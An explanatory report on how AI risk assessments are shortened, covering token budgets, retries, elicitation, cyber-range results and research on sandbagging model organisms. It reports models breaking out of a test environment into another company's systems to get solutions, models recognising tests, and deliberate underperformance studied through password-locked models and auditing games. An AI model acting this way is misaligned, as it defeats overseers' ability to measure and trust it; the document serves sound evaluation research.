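# What is lost when AI risk assessments are shortened or automated

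## What an AI risk assessment does and where it gets shortened

An AI risk assessment is an organised attempt to find out whether an AI model could cause serious harm, usually before its developer releases it. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, and a model acting against the people who run it. Developers do most of this testing themselves, while private firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) do some of it. A bad result can delay a release, restrict who gets access, or require the developer to add safeguards.

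Thorough testing is slow and expensive. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, designed an example protocol for risks from autonomous systems that a small team could finish on a few million dollars, which it considered cheap compared with the cost of training a leading model. Outside testers also complain of short testing windows, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). So evaluators take shortcuts, often for good reasons. The full protocol is the most thorough version of an assessment that evaluators run in practice, and a light protocol is the same assessment with one or more shortcuts. The main question about any light protocol is how many dangerous models it lets through that the full protocol would have caught.

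### Capabilities, propensities and the ways of testing them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do if someone, or the model itself, tries to make it happen. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving users or breaking rules. A model can fail one and pass the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which is dangerous without being misaligned. A model that breaks rules while trying to be helpful is misaligned but not dangerous in this way.

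The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, adopts this distinction. It lists fourteen capabilities as possible sources of risk, among them offensive hacking and evading human oversight, and separately lists ten propensities, including lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems. In practice, assessments tend to focus more on capabilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with human experts and other models on several capability tests but reports only one propensity test, for honesty.

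*Safety by Measurement*, a literature review by Grey and Segerie (2025), defines capabilities as what a model can do when pushed to the limit, and propensities as what it tends to do by default. Capability tests therefore become less reliable when evaluators push the model less hard, while propensity tests are affected more when the situation looks artificial or there are too few runs for a rare behaviour to turn up.

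Evaluations in the narrow sense use fixed tasks and scoring so that evaluators can repeat them on the next model. In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise spend time trying to get harmful output from the model and follow up whatever looks promising. An audit is an outside party's check on a developer, and a guest on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that it can cover the company's practices and staff as well as the model. People use these terms loosely, though. The European code, for example, counts red-teaming as one method of model evaluation.

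### One assessment from start to finish

In April 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, and described the work in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation is a good example of an assessment because most of the steps are visible.

An assessment starts from a threat. CSIS wants evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources that actor already has, and the bottleneck the model would remove. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches thresholds to such threats. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Evaluators can shorten the assessment by skipping this work and running whatever benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is available. This saves expert time and requires no sensitive information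 about real attackers. But AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that nobody can turn a test score into a statement about risk without careful risk modelling.

Then someone has to build the tasks. AISI gave Mythos Preview short hacking puzzles and two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Evaluators can save a lot of work by using only the puzzles, or by generating the scenarios from templates or with another model. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building a later AISI range, while the fastest successful run on it used about $50 of computing.

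Elicitation means drawing out a model's real ability. AISI does this by tuning prompts and settings, fine-tuning the model on related tasks, getting round its refusals, and building a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. A light protocol uses only a standard prompt and scaffold, which saves skilled labour on every new model. Outside testers sometimes have to use a light protocol because fuller elicitation depends on access that the developer must grant.

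AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones and capped the text the model could read and write in each at 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress as it neared that cap. Fewer attempts and a lower cap save computing power and waiting time.

A script can easily grade a task that asks a model to capture a hidden string of text. Open-ended answers need an expert, or a second model working from an expert's marking scheme, and AISI calibrates such automated graders against human scores. Letting the automated grader work alone shortens the process and saves its most expensive hours, but the grader may miss how a model got its result. According to CSIS, OpenAI models in a July 2026 cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the test solutions. A script that checked only final answers would have marked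 those tasks as solved.

Evaluators next interpret the results. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It went no further because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Evaluators also compare results with those of earlier models and people, and sometimes run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. Checking a score against a fixed pass mark takes far less work than interpreting it this way.

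In the last step, decision-makers consider the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. If the automated tests stay below their preset thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so an ability those tests miss may never be examined. The group can also order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity after preliminary tests of its upcoming model Astra, so it took a cautious approach and scaled up testing of its safeguards. The shortcut at this stage is to reuse an earlier verdict, which can save most of the work of a new assessment. A model that OpenAI has fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a jump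 in ability.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose that evaluators run a light protocol on 200 models, and that 20 of these are truly dangerous. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 9 | 171 | 180 |

Sensitivity, called "recall" in OpenAI's framework, is the share of dangerous models that a protocol flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless models that it leaves unflagged, here 171 of 180, or 95%. The eight dangerous models that went unflagged are false negatives.

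In this table, the protocol gave the right answer for 183 of 200 models (91.5%) but missed two in every five dangerous ones. When dangerous models are rare, overall accuracy is a very poor guide to how many of them a protocol catches. A developer who reports only how often two protocols agree may therefore be unintentionally hiding a large loss of sensitivity.

### Rare successes and failed tests

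Many misses come down to chance. Let *p* be the probability that a model succeeds on a single try. It fails that try with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent it fails all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* = 2%, five tries reveal the ability about 10% of the time, and a hundred tries about 87% of the time. Five tries is realistic, since AISI averaged five runs per puzzle for recent models, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers report some results over five tries. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. If that was its true success rate, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of ending without a takeover.

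Whether a 2% success rate matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only one success, so the relevant figure is the chance of succeeding at least once. For an attacker who gets caught after the first failure, the average success rate is more informative. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on one test suite and 20 of 22 challenges solved at least once on another.

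The formula assumes independent tries, so it can make testing look more thorough than it was. If the model fails because the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, the hundredth try will fail for the same reason as the first.

A failed capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with other prompts, other tools or more effort, and there is no principled way to tell whether the effort was the best possible. The paper's example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in one attempt each, and all of them when it could retry. OpenAI's framework also treats any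 one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

The one range Mythos Preview failed to complete was "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the run gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model solved the range in three of ten attempts, but this does not settle what the earlier version could have done.

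Failed tests still have some value. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the ability, though they doubt that current evaluations manage it. A failure after weeks of skilled effort is decent evidence about what an amateur could achieve, and much stronger evidence than a failure after one afternoon with a default prompt, even if both reports record a score of zero. Under the European code, developers should include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

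Propensities are even harder to assess. Evaluators can put a model in a situation where it appears able to misbehave unseen. Misbehaviour there is informative, but good behaviour proves little because the model may have recognised the test. There is also no outside attacker whose skill limits how hard evaluators need to look.

### An imperfect yardstick

The table above shows which models are actually dangerous, which no real evaluator knows. The usual substitute for that knowledge is to run the full protocol as well and see what the light one misses. AISI treats what lighter testing misses as an open scientific question for its own three tiers, including whether the lower tiers produce false negatives.

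But the full protocol also misses dangerous models. If it flags 16 of the 20, including all 12 that the light protocol found, then the light protocol's sensitivity measured against it is 12 of 16, or 75%. Its true sensitivity is 12 of 20, or 60%. The comparison reveals four of the light protocol's misses but not the four that both protocols share. As long as the full protocol's flags are correct, the light protocol has missed at least as many models as the comparison shows, and both protocols may miss the same models even when they agree perfectly.

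### The case for speed

The argument for cheap tests is strong. If a full assessment costs ten times as much as a light one, the budget for light tests on all 200 models in the invented example would pay for 20 full ones. If evaluators pick those 20 at random, the sample will contain two dangerous models on average, of which the full protocol will find 1.6. The light protocol misses some dangerous models but finds 12. It also raises nine false alarms. Full follow-up tests on all 21 flagged models would roughly double the bill, but the advantage would still be large.

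Real testing programmes face a similar trade-off between depth and coverage. AISI estimates one to two weeks for its lightest, automated tier, including checks and reporting, while the testing alone can take several weeks in its heaviest tier. AISI acknowledges that the light tier has low accuracy, but it allows many tests across many areas. Red-teamers cover fewer topics and usually try each scenario once. OpenAI wants automated evaluations, validated by periodic deep dives, because it now releases improved models more often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a testing company, holds 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. At several weeks per model, one team would need years to produce that many reports.

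The timing of tests also matters. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its development, and external testers have often seen only the last one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing outside evaluators within the company with the same access as employees, which is expensive. But its point about timing is a reason not to spend the whole budget on one test at the end. The European Commission's code takes a middle course, with "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points throughout a model's life and a full assessment before it goes on the market.

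How much repeated light testing can make up for weak tests depends on why the tests miss dangerous models. If each check catches a dangerous model 60% of the time and the misses are independent, at least one of five checks on successive checkpoints will catch it about 99% of the time. If every check misses the model for the same reason, such as a missing tool or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), five checks do no better than one.

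## Smaller computing budgets and fewer tries per task

The simplest way to make a capability evaluation cheaper is to stop each run sooner. Evaluators set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write on one task (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Some cap turns, hours or money instead. Evaluators also decide how many answers the model may submit in a run and how many separate runs it gets.

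Readers of the results often can't tell how tight these limits were. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 published accounts of benchmark results and found that 42 did not give a token limit and 28 did not give the number of answers the model could submit.

The effect of cutting the computing budget is easier to measure than that of most shortcuts, because a long run contains every shorter one. An evaluator who has run a model to 50 million tokens can look up what the score would have been with a cap of 2 million, as long as the model does not change how it works based on the cap.

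### The cumulative success curve

Take a batch of long runs and note how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task in each. The cumulative success curve gives the share of runs solved by token count *t*. In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, run *i* has a final score *s*ᵢ, which is 1 if the model solved the task at any point and 0 if it never did, and κᵢ is the token count at which the run first reached that score. For *N* runs, the curve is

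S(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ · **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*)

where **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*) equals 1 if the run had reached its score by *t*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a model solves a task in three of ten runs, after 1, 3 and 20 million tokens. The curve then stands at 20% at 5 million tokens and at 30% at 20 million, so an evaluator with a 5-million cap would have reported 20%.

Raising the token cap can't lower the score, because a solved run stays solved, so the score at one cap is a lower bound on the score at any larger cap. If the score is still rising steeply at the cap, the bound is probably loose, because some failed runs would have succeeded with more tokens.

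To judge whether a curve is still rising, the paper compares the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Growth is the number of percentage points a tenfold larger budget would add if the curve kept the slope of its last doubling. Because log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a rise of 3 points over the last doubling means growth of about 10 points. The paper treats growth below 1 point as weak, which corresponds to a rise of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

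### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, ran six models from two families: Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The models came out between May 2025 and March 2026. Each worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 jobs for the model to do through a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 problems in real software projects
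- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 hard academic questions from many fields
- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations, which a grader scores against physicians' criteria

The paper also reuses AISI's data from two hacking tests. Ten models had tried 71 of AISI's short hacking puzzles (capture-the-flag tasks), and five had tried The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated network. None of the seven benchmarks tests a propensity, and only the hacking tests directly measure a dangerous capability.

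The models had five runs per task in each of two conditions. In the first, they received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer. In the second, they were told whether each answer was right (or given a score, on HealthBench), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The hacking tests used only a version of the second condition. On the other five tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model stopped the run if three or more successive answers were equivalent. When a transcript grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary.

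The paper then compared scores at its own large caps with scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations. For the two software benchmarks, it had to estimate the typical budget from time and turn limits, and it used the top of the range as the starting point.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
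| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains come from the paper, averaged over models and both conditions. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

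On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, models score on average about 12 points lower with the typical computing budget than they do with a larger one. This gap varies widely between models, and the paper gives margins of ±11 and ±10 points for the two averages. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger added only a third of a point, and all six models' scores had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro are also nearly flat at the top of its usual budget range.

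The gain on TerminalBench is also small, but the tested budget was only about a third larger than the typical one, which left little room for improvement. Relative to its size, that increase produced almost as large a gain as the one on FrontierMath, and at 10 million tokens all six models were still above the paper's threshold for growth.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports that software engineering performance rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. It names the same two software benchmarks on which McFadyen and colleagues found gains of about 1 point or less. But the paper starts from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, the upper ends of the usual ranges, and AISI starts from 1 million, which is near the lower end of both. Most of the improvement comes between those starting points. (AISI does not specify whether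 25% means percentage points or a proportional rise. From a score of 50%, a proportional rise would be 12.5 points.)

The lower starting point is realistic. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours. Cutting the budget from 10 million tokens to 7 million loses very little, but cutting it to 1 million loses a lot.

### More answers or more runs

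Evaluators can also save computation by letting the model answer each task only once. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the share of solved tasks rose from the first answer to the highest level reached with later ones. The gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at about 17 points. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench each gained about 14, TerminalBench about 10 and FrontierMath about 6. On every benchmark except FrontierMath, the later answers added more than the larger token budget did.

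Evaluators can get most of the gain from allowing more answers with far fewer than 999. Three answers were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and three or four were enough on SWE-Bench Pro. On these benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, and few ran out of tokens. Limiting the model to four answers would therefore lose little of the gain there. Reaching 90% took 12 or 13 answers on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, it took five answers with feedback and 14 without.

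Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Whether evaluators should give feedback depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, so a test without feedback is harder than the real task. Users can rarely check answers to open-ended expert questions this way, so testing with feedback may overstate what they could get from the model.

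The scores without feedback may also be too high, because the paper scores each run by its best answer, even if the model later abandoned that answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then switched to a worse one.

Evaluators can spend a fixed number of tokens on one long run or split them among several short runs in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of that budget each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

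| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

For questions that a model can answer in one go, short runs are clearly the better use of a budget. For work with tools over many steps, ten short runs do worse than one long run until the total budget is very large, because each run ends before the model has made much progress. Even at the largest budget, three of the six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. An evaluator short of money for such long tasks should probably reduce the number of runs before their length. The paper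 did not make this comparison for the hacking tests, which most resemble the benchmarks in the bottom half of the table.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably too high. A language model grades that benchmark, and one mistakenly high grade among ten runs is enough for a task to count as solved. In the paper's comparison with two stronger models, the grader's errors were large and about as often too low as too high. The paper argues that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of this measure. The Humanity's Last Exam result is more reliable, because the grader there accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

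### Hacking tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a study run with Irregular. AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens and Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns, and both tested models from before and during November 2025. Before that month, extra budget had rarely changed the results because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, but the newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

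The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Under a 10 million cap, which is generous by the field's standards, evaluators would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' abilities. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold that matters for a release decision. It also acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

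AISI summarises results on its hacking puzzles as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. According to AISI, the best models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who reported only the first figure would understate the horizon these models can reach by a factor of about seven.

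The 14-hour estimate is shaky, though. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the longest puzzle in the suite at 12 hours and counts only six that take eight hours or more, so the estimate extends beyond the data. According to the same post, without the low cap the models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in budget, and both figures are well within the range of puzzle lengths.

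AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap when it tracks trends so that the tasks stay hard enough to measure progress and results from different years stay comparable. But for models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half months.

The low cap works just as well for some purposes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two models whose parameters anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models that performed most like them. The matches at 2.5 million tokens stayed the same when AISI repeated the comparison at 50 million with more tasks. Evaluators who only want to know which older model a new one resembles may therefore be able to use the smaller budget, but they can't use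 it to measure how much either model could do.

Cyber ranges need far larger token budgets than puzzles. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million, and McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models were still improving at that budget. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, had plateaued at a low level, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had plateaued after completing most of the steps. A plateau can therefore mean that a model is too weak to use more tokens or that it has little left to solve.

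The newest range results are from December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The running times are the most useful figures for choosing a cap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, GPT-6 Astra would have solved the range in at most 5 of its 11 completed runs. A five-hour limit would have produced no successes, because the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

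GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that this model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A setup error also gave all three models more initial access than AISI intended, so the successes don't cleanly measure the ability to break in from outside.

### Long tasks and newer models

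A fixed token cap limits models most on the longest tasks, because a cap that leaves enough tokens for short tasks may make long ones impossible. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task with the time a skilled human needs. Tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Wasteful behaviour by the models is unlikely to explain the pattern, since AISI counted only the successful runs that used the fewest tokens.

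AISI's rule of thumb is that a model uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. These round figures rise too fast to match the fitted exponent, by which a working week of about 40 hours should need at most 40 times the tokens of an hour-long task. They are best read as a warning that long tasks need very large token budgets.

Results also vary widely around the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles in every attempt under a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, although each puzzle would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved five of the six in every attempt under the same cap, and it solved the sixth in every attempt when the cap was removed.

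Token caps also tend to underestimate newer models more than older ones. An older model that fails a hard task usually lacks the ability to solve it even with more tokens, while a newer one is more likely to be still making progress when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues ranked models by release date and by how steeply their curves rose after the first successes. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Except for capture-the-flag, these correlations are based on only six models.

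Newer models mostly improved by solving harder tasks, where a cap can matter more, and by solving them more consistently. But they also used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, which reduces how much they lose to a cap. On Zero Energy, for example, a one-day limit would have removed more of the older GPT-6 Astra's successes than of GPT-6.2 Astra's. A cap's effect depends on how long the tasks are compared with what the model can manage. A small cap may be harmless on tasks well within the model's reach, but it may decide the result on tasks near the limit of its ability. Those tasks matter most in a risk assessment because they show whether the model can do something its predecessors could not. Evaluators who checked their cap on last year's models therefore need to check it again on newer ones.

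### What the larger budget costs

With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Five runs on each of 71 puzzles come to 355 runs, or about $3,550 per model. AISI estimates that a run on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs add about $850, for a total of about $4,400.

A lower cap on the puzzles saves less than the $3,550, since the shorter runs cost money too. If 8% of the 71 puzzles need between 10 and 50 million tokens, a 10-million-token cap loses about six of them. That seems a poor trade for a developer about to release a leading model, and the saving is trivial compared with the few million dollars METR estimated for its full example protocol.

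The argument is weaker for very long tasks. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch, asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and one recent model used up to a billion tokens in a run. At the Opus price, a run of that length would cost about $850, and 355 of them about $300,000. On the hacking tasks, each further gain of the same size requires doubling the budget again. Long runs also take time, which matters if an outside tester has only a week with the model.

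A 100-million-token run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, evaluators have little financial reason to keep the token cap low, and attackers will have no reason to limit their token use either.

### Checking a cap

Evaluators who can't afford the largest budget on every task need a way to tell whether the budget they chose is adequate. One possible measure is the cost per success, which Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. It estimates what an attacker who can keep retrying should expect to pay. The firm argues that for some cyberattacks, the price of another attempt is the only barrier left.

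AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several token caps. At very low caps, it is high because almost no runs succeed. It falls as more runs succeed, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the cap where the cost per success is lowest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator makes ten runs and looks at three possible caps:

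| Cap (tokens) | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| 20 million | $60 | 5 | $12 |
| 50 million | $120 | 6 | $20 |

Cost per success is lowest at a cap of 20 million tokens, which makes that the best cap for an attacker who wants successes as cheaply as possible. But it excludes the sixth success, which cost another $60, and a determined attacker would gladly pay that. If the sixth run was the only one to solve some especially dangerous task, the evaluator has missed the most important result. Minimizing cost per success is therefore a sensible way to decide how much to spend, but it measures the limit of a model's ability rather poorly. If no run succeeds, cost per success is undefined and can't be used to choose a cap.

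Many evaluators instead report the score at which the curve levels off. METR (2026) points out that this score is not well defined if the curve never levels off. Evaluators can also fix a target score and report the smallest budget that reaches it, but this gives a finite answer only for models that can reach the target.

AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget" for its own tests, which it would find by raising the cap until a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, stops increasing. This suits a risk assessment better than using the smallest budget that produces a success, because one newly solved hard task counts even if it barely changes the average. AISI has not yet settled on a definition. A usable one would have to state how many runs are needed and how far to raise the cap beyond the apparent plateau.

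Small samples make both decisions difficult. On FrontierMath, each model had 60 runs per condition. One extra success in the last doubling raises the score by 1.7 points, which puts growth at the cap at about 5.5, more than five times the paper's threshold. A single lucky run can therefore make a flat curve look like it is still rising. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model might make no progress between 10 and 20 million tokens and then get past the obstacle at 30 million. Time limits, turn limits and a poor scaffold can also flatten the curve, so evaluators should check why the last runs failed before concluding that more tokens would not have helped.

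AISI also hopes to use lower-budget runs to forecast performance at high budgets, which would avoid much of the expense. One of its own results suggests this could be hard. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then it stalled. A forecast based on the first eleven steps would have rated the two models equal.

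## Less work on drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation aims to remove obstacles that a larger token budget can't overcome, such as refusals, missing tools and deliberate underperformance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would.

### The elicitation ladder

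Elicitation techniques form a rough ladder, from a plain prompt to fine-tuning on the task itself.

| Step | Main cost | Abilities it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The test runs alone | Those the model shows any user |
| Tuned prompt and worked examples | Staff time and repeat runs for each type of task | Those masked by a misunderstanding of the task or answer format |
| Tools and scaffold | Engineering and debugging | Those that depend on running code, looking things up or keeping track of long work |
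| Version without refusals | The developer's cooperation, or a little fine-tuning | Those the model openly declines to use |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Permission to train the model, and good solutions to train it on | Those the model conceals or fails to apply |

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines set a fairly high minimum for this work. Evaluators should test a model that has had at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and give it a command line, space to reason and a way to handle tasks too long for its memory. They should then read the failed runs and sort the failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. Spurious failures, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or a bug that cuts off the model's instructions, have easy fixes that would work on almost any task. Evaluators fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning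 about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to overcome them on practice tasks but still count them as failures in the final test.

METR describes these categories as informed guesses it had not tested. They still show what evaluators lose by recording only the score, because a model that refuses a task and a model that can't do it both score zero.

### Recovering planted abilities

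To measure what each elicitation technique recovers, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made such models in two ways. They trained password-locked models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it did not. They made circuit-broken models by adding a second round of training that disrupts the model's internal processing whenever the password is missing. Each model's performance with the password shows what it can do, so any shortfall that remains after elicitation without the password is ability the technique missed.

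The researchers used multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and programming problems that required working code. They tried several techniques:

- giving worked examples in the prompt
- writing the beginning of the model's answer for it
- steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations while it runs
- anti-refusal training, which teaches the model to comply with requests it would normally decline
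- fine-tuning on the task

On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden knowledge from both kinds of model, though this was somewhat harder with the circuit-broken ones. Combining techniques helped, but steering failed. On the programming problems, only the two kinds of training recovered the circuit-broken models' ability, so an evaluator who tried only prompting would have recorded these models as poor at programming.

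Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, suggest why circuit-breaking is so stubborn. In the simpler locks they studied, the model's early layers set what amounts to one internal dial to "underperform", and a later layer reads the dial before settling on an answer. The researchers reset the dial between those two points and measured how much of the gap this closed:

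recovery = (score after the edit − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer on circuit-broken models, because circuit breaking rewrites the model's whole internal state over many consecutive layers. Fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, changes the weights of all those layers. The type of task probably matters too, since a multiple-choice question needs one correct letter but a program has to be almost entirely correct.

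Resetting the dial takes little effort, but evaluators can't yet do it on an unfamiliar model. Tan and colleagues found the dial by comparing runs in which the model was underperforming with runs in which it wasn't, and an evaluator doesn't know which runs are which.

### Auditing games

In a real assessment, nobody knows in advance whether the model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) recreated that uncertainty. Researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic had a red team prepare five models. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests.

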